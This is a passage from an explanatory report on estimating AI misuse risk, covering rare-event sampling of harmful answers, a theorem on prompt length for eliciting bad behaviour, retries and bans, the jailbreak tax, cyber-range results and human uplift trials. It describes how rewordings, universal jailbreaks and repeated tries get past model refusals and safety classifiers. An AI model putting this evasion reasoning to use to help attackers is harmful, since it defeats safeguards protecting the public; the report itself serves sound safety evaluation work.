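Both forecasting methods need estimates of *p*, and plain sampling takes many answers when *p* is small. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls it infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁹, a tester would need three billion answers for a 95% chance of seeing a single harmful one.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from that version. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimate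 for the original is then 20% ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. The tester would see about 100 harmful answers in 500 samples from the unsafe version, but probably none in 500 from the original. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It samples only from the original and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for the rare outcome. Both methods read the model's internal activity, so an outside tester with ordinary paid access can't use them.

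Even an accurate *p* applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An evaluator who samples a thousand answers to one wording can therefore miss a weakness that a few dozen wordings would reveal.

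Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. They split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the worst case for entirely new requests would be harder.

### Learning, bans and recognising a good answer

The repeated-attempt formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failures. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adapt to earlier answers, whose *p* rises from one try to the next. Tries can also fail together, which makes repetition less useful. If each of ten tries has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% when the tries are independent, but only 10% when a single classifier decision settles all ten.

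Bans limit the number of tries. Suppose each failed try leads to a ban with probability *q*, and the attacker carries on until he either succeeds or loses his account. Then

chance of success before a ban = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

With a *p* of 1% and a *q* of 5%, the attacker's chance of success is 17%, however many tries he is willing to make. Using ten accounts raises it to 84% if the developer doesn't connect them. Rate limits also restrict the number of tries. At one try a minute, a million tries take almost two years, and the price of each try may stop him sooner.

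Neither measure does much about a million people who try once each, because one of them may get a harmful answer before the developer has any reason to ban the account. Only harmful requests count as tries, so if one message in a thousand is harmful, a billion messages contain a million tries.

The attacker must also recognize when he has succeeded. Refusals are easy to discard, but a wrong answer can look much like a right one. If 20 answers look equally convincing, only one is correct, and he can test only one, his chance of success is 5%, although the search would count as a success under the formula. An attacker can often test software exploits by running the code, but he may need weeks to find out whether a laboratory protocol works. The difficulty of recognizing success also limits retries within a task of several steps.

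Researchers rely on automatic judges, whose mistakes also accumulate over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 tries per request it would report a harmful answer for 63% of the requests that never produced one. Biroli had people check a sample of answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. These reviewers agreed with only 14% of the answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. High success rates after thousands of tries, including the 74% that Angell and colleagues found, could therefore be partly due to judging errors.

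### A continuous measure of risk

A test that records one answer as safe or harmful doesn't show how likely the model was to answer differently. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, propose measuring risk across the ways an answer might begin. For each request, they took the 100 most likely first tokens, sampled 100 answers starting with each, and calculated the share that a judge marked as harmful. Averaging these shares, weighted by how often the model would choose each first token, gives roughly the elicitation probability. An unweighted average shows how widespread the risk is across possible first tokens.

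They applied this to 100 harmful requests and three open models, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. For many requests, the most likely opening led to no harmful answers. But of these apparently safe requests, 53% for Gemma 3, 68% for Gemma 4 and 35% for Qwen 3.8 had another opening that led to a harmful answer at least half the time.

Those figures may overstate the risk, because a model may almost never choose the risky opening. For unmodified requests to Gemma 4, the average was 3.5% when openings were weighted by their probability and 14% when they were not. The weighted figure is the better guide to what an attacker gets by sending a request to a commercial service. The unweighted figure is more relevant when attackers run the model themselves, because they have more control over how its answers start.

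The proposal makes the probability continuous but keeps a yes-or-no judgement of each answer, so a barely useful paragraph counts as much as a complete set of instructions. It also takes up to 10,000 answers per request, so a developer would probably save it for a few especially dangerous requests. Zhou and Wang present it as an addition to attack success rates.

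## How the number of steps changes the estimate

One harmful answer is rarely enough to do serious damage. The ferry attack takes four steps and building a weapon takes many more, so an attacker who relies on a model needs a series of good answers. "Path length" can mean the amount of text it takes to get a single harmful answer, which affects how hard the safeguards are to get past and is better called *prompt length*. It can also mean the number of steps in the harmful project, which affects how much the attacker loses when safeguards work only some of the time.

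### How long a prompt has to be

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any behaviour that a model has a non-zero chance of showing. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. Before any prompt, the ill-behaved component has a small weight, α. Every sentence of a prompt shifts the weights, because text typical of one component makes that component more likely to produce what comes next. The number β measures how easy the two are to tell apart. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component multiplies its odds by at least e^β on average (strictly, the average is of the logarithm). The theorem guarantees that a prompt of this length is enough:

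prompt length in sentences = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) ÷ β

Here ε is how close the model's average behaviour has to come to the ill-behaved component's, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Suppose β is 5, ε is 0.1 and α is one in a billion. The formula gives a prompt of about five sentences. If further training reduces α to one in a trillion, the formula gives just over six, so the prompt grows by little more than a sentence when the behaviour becomes a thousand times rarer. By contrast, an attacker who simply repeats a fixed input needs a thousand times as many tries if its elicitation probability falls a thousandfold. However, the theorem concerns the length of a prompt that works and doesn't measure how long it takes to find one.

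Wolf and colleagues extended the result to three common situations:

- If the developer puts its own instructions before the user's text, the attacker's prompt has to grow roughly in proportion to those instructions.
- In a conversation, the model's refusals strengthen the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more to offset them.
- If the developer generates *n* answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the required length grows by ln *n* ÷ β. With a β of 5, choosing from 100 answers adds less than one sentence.

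Wolf and colleagues also tested Llama 2, an open model, using a second copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. The fitted values implied that the model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. In a version without safety training, β was a fifth as large, which suggests that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. If β rises fivefold, a behaviour's weight α must fall from one in 100 to one in 10 billion to keep ln(1/α) ÷ β the same.

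The proof needs the strong assumptions that the ill-behaved component behaves badly whatever the prompt and that the two components stay distinguishable however long the text gets. The tests covered attitudes, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, rather than technical help, and no prompt can bring out knowledge that a model lacks. The theorem also doesn't cover the classifiers that developers have since put around their models. A classifier can block every answer, whereas a developer that picks the best of *n* answers still shows one of them. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks even for systems with classifiers, but that finding concerns particular systems and doesn't follow from the theorem.

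### Fifty steps with partial answers

To show how safeguards affect a long project, Sharma and colleagues added a simple model to their study of Anthropic's classifiers. A project has *N* steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the AI model's answer is as detailed as a helpful-only model's, 50% of the time if it has half the detail, and 5% of the time otherwise. From the results of their best red teamer, they assumed that an attacker facing the safeguards gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the other 40%. The chance of completing one step is then

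0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

Over 50 steps, an attacker with a helpful-only model succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. With safeguards, the probability is 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. The safeguards reduce the chance of success about 36,000-fold, although they never withhold more than half of an answer. Sharma and colleagues simulated the process and report a median reduction of 100,000-fold. The median reduction can be larger than the one calculated from averages because a few attackers get full detail on unusually many steps, which raises the average chance of success.

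The effect is small for a short project. Over the four steps of the ferry attack, the same rates give 81% without safeguards and 35% with them.

The reduction is large because Sharma and colleagues draw the level of detail independently at each step, so an attacker almost never gets full answers throughout. If one draw instead applied to the whole project, because the attacker's jailbreak either works fully or doesn't, he would have a 60% chance of keeping the full 7.7% chance of success and a 40% chance of having almost none. His overall chance of success would be 4.6%, so the safeguards would have reduced it by only 40%.

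The truth probably lies between these cases. Sharma and colleagues worry about universal jailbreaks because one method works for most of the questions in a project, so the steps are probably not separate draws. But their red teamer's results varied from question to question, so a single draw probably doesn't fit either. If the 50 steps fall into five groups of ten and the level of detail is the same within each group, the reduction is about 13-fold.

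The estimate also depends heavily on the per-step success rate. Raising that rate from 77% to 80% makes success over 50 steps almost seven times as likely, and no red-teaming exercise can measure it that precisely. The number of steps is also partly the evaluator's choice. Dividing the same project into 100 smaller steps and keeping the 77% rate gives a far lower probability, although the project has not changed. An attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests may get a full answer more often at each step, but he may also add steps and has to combine the answers himself.

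An attacker's ability without AI sets a floor on his chance of success. Someone with a 90% chance of completing each step alone has a 0.5% chance of finishing all 50, and if he can ignore bad answers, they needn't lower that chance. Safeguards can then reduce his chance of success by at most about 15-fold, from 7.7% to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They think the 60/40 split overstates what attackers can get, because it comes from the best of more than a hundred participants, who received feedback on their answers. They also note that real attackers could recover from some mistakes by asking again.

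### What retries do to a long project

Retrying greatly increases the attacker's chance of success. In the next table, the attacker can try each step up to three times, with a new answer and a new chance of success each time.

| Tries allowed per step | Success over 50 steps without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
| 2 | 88% | 6.6% | 13-fold |
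| 3 | 99% | 54% | 1.8-fold |

With three tries at each step, the chance that all three fail is 0.23³, or 1.2%, so each step succeeds 98.8% of the time. The extra effort is modest, since an attacker who completes the project needs about 63 tries on average, compared with 50 if every first try succeeds.

The 54% holds only if a second request can produce a better answer and the attacker notices each failure before moving on. If the safeguards always leave the same steps with half the detail, three tries at those steps succeed 87.5% of the time and the whole project succeeds 7.7% of the time. An attacker who discovers a failure only at the end has to repeat the whole project, and three complete attempts, each with a two-in-a-million chance of success, give a total chance of about six in a million. Retries therefore probably weaken safeguards more for cyberattacks, where failures show quickly,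 than for biological weapons.

### Estimating success on tasks that models rarely finish

The 95% and 50% in this model are assumptions. Evaluators would rather measure an AI model's chance of completing a long task, but if it succeeds once in 3,000 runs, they may never see a success. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to address this problem.

The *milestone method* divides a task into subtasks that the model has to complete in order. Testers start the model at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measure how often it reaches the next, and multiply the results:

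chance of success = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(last, given all before it)

Suppose a task has five milestones and the model passes each 20% of the time. On average, it completes the whole task once in 3,125 runs. If testers run the task 500 times, they have an 85% chance of seeing no successes. If they instead test each milestone 100 times, they can expect about 20 successes per milestone, enough for a usable estimate.

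For tasks that a model can't complete even in pieces, Phuong and colleagues proposed *expert best-of-N*. At each step the model writes *N* possible continuations, and the testers sort them from most to least probable. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. The further down it is, the more help the expert has given. Picking the continuation in position *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, so the first costs 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the third 3.6. Each bit halves the estimate of what the model would have done alone:

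chance of success = 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …

If an expert picks the first continuation twice and then the third, the estimate is ½ × ½ × 1/12, or about 2%.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo could sometimes complete, so that the true success rates could be measured. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems in sequence. For the milestone method, the researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and sampled each milestone 100 times. When a run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, just one of the ten true rates fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, as it would for an attacker, seven fell outside, and the method consistently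 underestimated the model's success rate.

The underestimates arise because a model can reach the right result while skipping milestones or passing them out of order. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method, and they expect larger errors on complex real-world work. Sharma and colleagues also assume that nobody can finish without completing every listed step, so their model has the same weakness.

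Expert best-of-N did worse, with estimates that were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates. The formula halves the estimate at each step even when the expert accepts the model's first suggestion, so a model that needed no help on a ten-step task would get an estimate of one in 1,024. Over 50 steps, the estimate would be about one in a quadrillion. The correct factor for each step is the weight used in importance sampling, which is close to 1 when almost any continuation would work.

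Milestones and expert best-of-N both reduce variance, so their estimates change less from one set of runs to the next. For a safety test, this can be worse than widely scattered estimates, because several teams could get similar low figures and take the agreement as confirmation. Neither method gives a safe upper limit on what a model can do. Milestones are still useful for finding out where a model gets stuck, and expert best-of-N can bring out behaviour too rare to see otherwise, though it takes an expert's time at every step.

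### Multi-step cyber tests

The strongest models now complete some long attacks often enough for testers to count successes directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that starts after the attacker has gained initial access. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts in spring 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that range as an attack of only seven steps on an industrial control system.

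The shorter attack was therefore harder. If steps were independent and equally difficult, a 60% success rate over 32 steps would mean 98.4% per step, while 30% over seven steps would mean 84%. A forecaster who applied the 84% from Cooling Tower to The Last Ones would have predicted success in 0.4% of attempts. Ten attempts per range is a small sample, but chance can't explain the gap between 0.4% and the observed 60%. A forecaster can't predict much from the number of steps without some measure of how hard each one is.

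These networks were small and undefended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is evidence about *c*, an attacker's chance of success with full help, but not about *g*, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. The range also makes the milestone method harder to apply, because testers can't easily set milestones along a route they didn't plan.

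Finding a route used to be much of the work in a multi-step attack. AISI describes a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data. Exploiting it took five independent steps, and AISI's engineers judged the path unintuitive and unlikely to come up in a routine review. One model found the path for less than £150 in tokens. When a search is that cheap, defenders can't rely on the number of steps alone to deter attackers.

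### Time horizons

Task length can be measured in human working time, which doesn't depend on how someone divides the task into steps. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has people attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to human time. A task has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task.

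*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. For cyber tasks, at 80% reliability and with a fixed limit on computation, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026, down from eight months in November 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend and completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure their limits.

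METR's data also suggest that retries help less than they would if every task had the same chance of success. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance on each try, three tries would raise the success rate to 87.5%. With METR's split, and a 50% chance per try on the mixed third, three tries would raise it to only about 63%. METR now runs each task six times, so a model might still succeed on a seventh try at a task it "always" fails. But if even a few steps are impossible for the model, the 54% in the retry table is too high. If 1% of steps are impossible, a 50-step project has a 39% chance of containing at least one, which the attacker would have to get past by other means.

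The horizons are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

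To use a horizon in a risk estimate, an evaluator needs the chance of success on projects of other lengths. The simplest assumption is that the model has the same chance of failing in every hour's worth of work, which turns the *N*-step model into

chance of success = 0.5^(project length ÷ horizon)

A model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 160-hour project, about a month's work for one person, 1.6% of the time. Three more doublings, which would take about 11 months at the present rate, would raise the horizon to 216 hours and the chance of success to 60%. The 1.6% may be too low, because METR's curve falls more slowly for very long tasks. It could also be too high for a real attack, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. A horizon measured on software is weak evidence about the physical steps in projects that depend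 on laboratory work.

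## What a successful jailbreak is worth to an attacker

Getting past a model's safeguards helps an attacker only if the model then answers well and the attacker could not have gotten equally good answers more easily. In the formula for the ferry case, *b* + *g* × (*c* − *b*), everyone who gets past the safeguards gains the full difference between *c*, the chance of success with the model's complete help, and *b*, the chance without it. This overstates the gain, because a jailbreak can make the answers worse, which lowers *c*, and web searches or other models may supply some of the same help, which raises *b*.

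### The jailbreak tax

Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and those who can would still need to know how well the same model answers without restraints. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers, mainly 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,000 school mathematics problems. They made open models refuse these subjects, either by instruction or by further training, and then attacked them with eight known jailbreaks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded the mathematics problems to trigger refusals, for example by changing a sum about apples into one about bombs. A third version of the problems, about unicorns and potions, let them check that odd wording alone wasn't causing the mistakes.

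They defined the loss as

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

Accuracy after a jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model normally gets 80% right and gets 60% after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax, which is the share of normal accuracy lost, is 25%.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku it reached 26%, even though some of the attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time. Jailbreaks with similar success rates had very different taxes, so a high attack success rate is a poor indicator of answer quality. Nikolić and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1, an open model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and found that the tax was about the same for the largest as for the smallest.

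Later evidence shows that stronger models lose less of their capability when jailbroken, which contradicts the earlier suggestion that attackers would often get poor answers however capable the model became. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty or from professional red teams. The researchers tried ten ways of putting each question and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would. The average loss fell from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 allowed to reason at length before answering.

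The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the five tests, with the jailbroken scores averaged over the 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
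| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Planning of cloning experiments | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of the remaining tax comes from the test in the last row, where Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its accuracy. It lost only 3.5% on average on the other four tests. But an attacker cares about how good the answers are, not how good they might have been without the jailbreak, and even on that last test a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did much better than Haiku 4.5 without a jailbreak.

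These percentages understate the loss in capability, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its total score on the biology knowledge test, but 47% of its score above what guessing would earn. The correction hardly matters for Opus 4.6 because it lost so little.

Zhu and colleagues think that weaker models often fail because they can't interpret the altered request, while stronger ones can and still have capacity left to answer the question. If none of the Llama models was capable enough to do both, that could explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no improvement with size. But the disagreement may have other causes, because the two groups also used different attacks and different kinds of model, and each compared sizes within a single family.

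### Estimates that counted on degraded answers

An average over 28 jailbreaks is the wrong figure for a risk estimate, because most of them don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest one got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts past them and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The versions that evaded the classifiers best didn't give worse answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer arguing that its model is safe shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse.

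In the ferry case, safeguards meant that only a quarter of attackers got the model's help, and the model was responsible for $4 million of harm a year. Suppose an attacker's chance of success falls in proportion to the drop in answer quality. An evaluator who assumed a tax of a third would lower the estimate to about $2.3 million. With a tax of 7.7% the estimate is $3.6 million, and with the strongest jailbreak it is nearly $4 million.

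Jailbreaks may still substantially reduce a model's performance on longer work. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 carry out open-ended biology tasks with tools, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 76%. The average is hard to interpret because much of the model's work stayed visible, so a real monitor would have flagged it, and because a determined attacker would have adapted the jailbreaks to the task better than the researchers did.

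Small losses in performance also add up over many steps. If a jailbreak makes each of 50 steps 2% less likely to succeed, the chance of completing all of them falls by almost two thirds. Retries would undo much of this when failures show quickly, so a developer could claim that the loss somewhat reduces misuse risk only for a long project whose mistakes stay hidden until the end. The developer would also need to measure the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

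### What the attacker could get elsewhere

An attacker can also search the web, use a weaker model that doesn't refuse, or download an open-weight model modified not to refuse. A jailbreak is worth what it adds to the best of these alternatives. Suppose the extortion gang could succeed 3% of the time with an open-weight model and 4.6% with a jailbroken commercial one. The jailbreak adds 1.6 percentage points, not the 3.6 that a comparison with no AI would give. If a successful attempt would bring in $500,000, the gang should be willing to pay up to $8,000 per attempt for the jailbreak, rather than $18,000.

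Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that web searches and open-weight models without safeguards were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions in one widely used test, most of the models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak. A red team that jailbreaks a leading model on such questions hasn't shown that an attacker gains anything, because the attacker could have answered them without that model.

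Harder questions exist, but they measure a model's knowledge and can't measure its safeguards. Developers use them to test for dangerous capabilities, and most are only adjacent to misuse, so they don't trigger refusals. Two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set.

Brown and colleagues propose tasks that meet three conditions:

- A weak model without safeguards does no better on them than guessing.
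- A strong model with safeguards refuses them.
- A strong helpful-only model can answer them.

They then measure

misuse uplift = success rate when attacking the strong model − success rate of the weak model

Such questions are rare. Brown and colleagues had a model write 4,800 candidates. Three strong models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them, and a model with safety training refused 1,227 of those. After removing the ones that weak models could answer, they kept 50 biology questions, about 1% of the total, and some more on cybersecurity. Models' scores on the new questions had a correlation of 0.94 with their general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for the older set.

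When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the 50 biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The most effective attack raised this to 50.6%, a large uplift over a small open model. With no attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% correctly and o3-mini 77.7%, so someone who wanted these answers in 2025 would have done better to ask either of those models than to jailbreak GPT-5. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as the attack, and a small open model is too weak a baseline if attackers can use something better.

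The test has only fifty questions, and an answer counted as correct if three models agreed on it, without an expert checking it. The weak models scored low partly because the selection process removed the questions they got right. The test will also become less useful as open-weight models improve and become able to answer questions that once required a leading model.

Comparison with alternatives can also mislead if every developer uses it. The disputed outputs from Claude Fable 5 seemed less serious once it emerged that other models could match them. But if an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and ten releases in a row each add half a percentage point, the chance rises to 6%, even though every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little. An estimate of what one release adds should therefore compare it with what is already available, while an estimate of the total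 harm from AI should use a world without these models as the baseline.

### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare what they achieve. Early trials found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, describes two of them. In one, by OpenAI, 100 participants did at most slightly better with GPT-4 on questions about creating biological threats. In the other, by the research organisation RAND, attack plans made with a model were about as viable as those made without one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

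Results on computer-based tasks changed as models improved. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts worked without AI and had much less time. The study was small, and ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work.

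A laboratory study gave a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working in a laboratory on five tasks modelled on the stages of producing a virus, with no instructor or written protocol. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

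On the main measure, four people with models (5.2%) and five people without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. They were also more likely to reach almost every intermediate step. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

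So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%. The result is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

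### Why the laboratory result doesn't limit newer models

The trial did not show why the models had helped so little. Better models would help if the obstacle was bad advice, but they might not help much if it was manual skill, which people learn by practice.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out why. They looked at a task that begins with a planning decision a person can make entirely at a computer. Of the 56 people in the model group originally counted as having asked for the right materials, only 12 (21%) succeeded, which made poor hands-on skill look like the problem. But many had asked for several materials at once and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

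Sixty people in the model group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had started from a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope much better with badly written questions. One wrong answer at an early step can block every later step, so uplift could rise sharply when a model stops making that mistake, even if its average score barely improves.

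Trials of this kind also take too long to keep up with new models. In a post about the study, METR (2026) puts the cost at $1.9 million and the preparation at more than a year's work for four people. Four new leading models came out while the study ran. METR proposes running a new trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. It accepts that a model may be on sale for months before a trial shows that it needs stronger safeguards. That delay is tolerable only if the developer can still strengthen the safeguards, which it can't do if the model's weights are public.

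Later evidence from stronger models suggests larger effects, at least on written plans. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, though even the best plans weren't fully viable. The trial assessed plans written by experts, so it can't replace a new laboratory trial with novices.

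Even a large effect in the laboratory would not raise risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Both figures could hold if, for example, novices like those in the trial accounted for a quarter of the original risk and only that quarter rose fivefold.

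### Uplift measured without safeguards

Most trials remove some or all of the safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's judgment that Claude Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers also applies to the version without safeguards.

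Such a trial estimates *c* − *b*, the gain from full help. The same people would gain less from the released model with its safeguards, because only some of them would get past the safeguards and those who did might get worse answers. Suppose a future trial without safeguards finds that a model raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. If a quarter of novices can get past the safeguards, the average gain is at most 3.75 points. Using the full 15 points for the safeguarded model would overstate its uplift at least fourfold, while multiplying an already reduced figure by *g* would count the effect of the safeguards twice.

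The 15 points are an upper figure only for people who are no better at using the model than the participants were. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so the novices got less from the models than they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. Attackers with more practice, or with better tools built around the model, could gain more than either group.

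How much safeguards reduce the gain also depends on whether the request triggers them. Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards on, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Many of the study's problems came from the kind of test that models rarely refuse, so the result doesn't show that people could get help as easily with an openly harmful request. But *g* may be close to 1 without a jailbreak for the parts of a harmful project that look like ordinary science.

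## Turning evasion cost into expected harm

The formula for the ferry case treats safeguards as a gate, so a share *g* of attackers gets the model's full help and the rest get none. In a project that takes months, safeguards can instead slow an attacker down, because jailbreaking takes time away from the project. How much this lowers his chance of success depends on how long he is prepared to keep going and how much he gains from each extra month.

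*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a calculation called an *uplift model*, which is part of the worked example that the AI Security Institute summarizes. Its attackers are novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

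### Inputs and equations

The model has seven inputs:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage per successful attempt
- *f(t)*, the willingness-to-pay distribution, or the share of actors who invest each amount of time *t*
- *p_none(t)*, the chance of success after time *t* without the AI model
- *p_pre(t)*, the same chance with an unguarded, helpful-only model
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests an actor would make per unit of time if nothing blocked them
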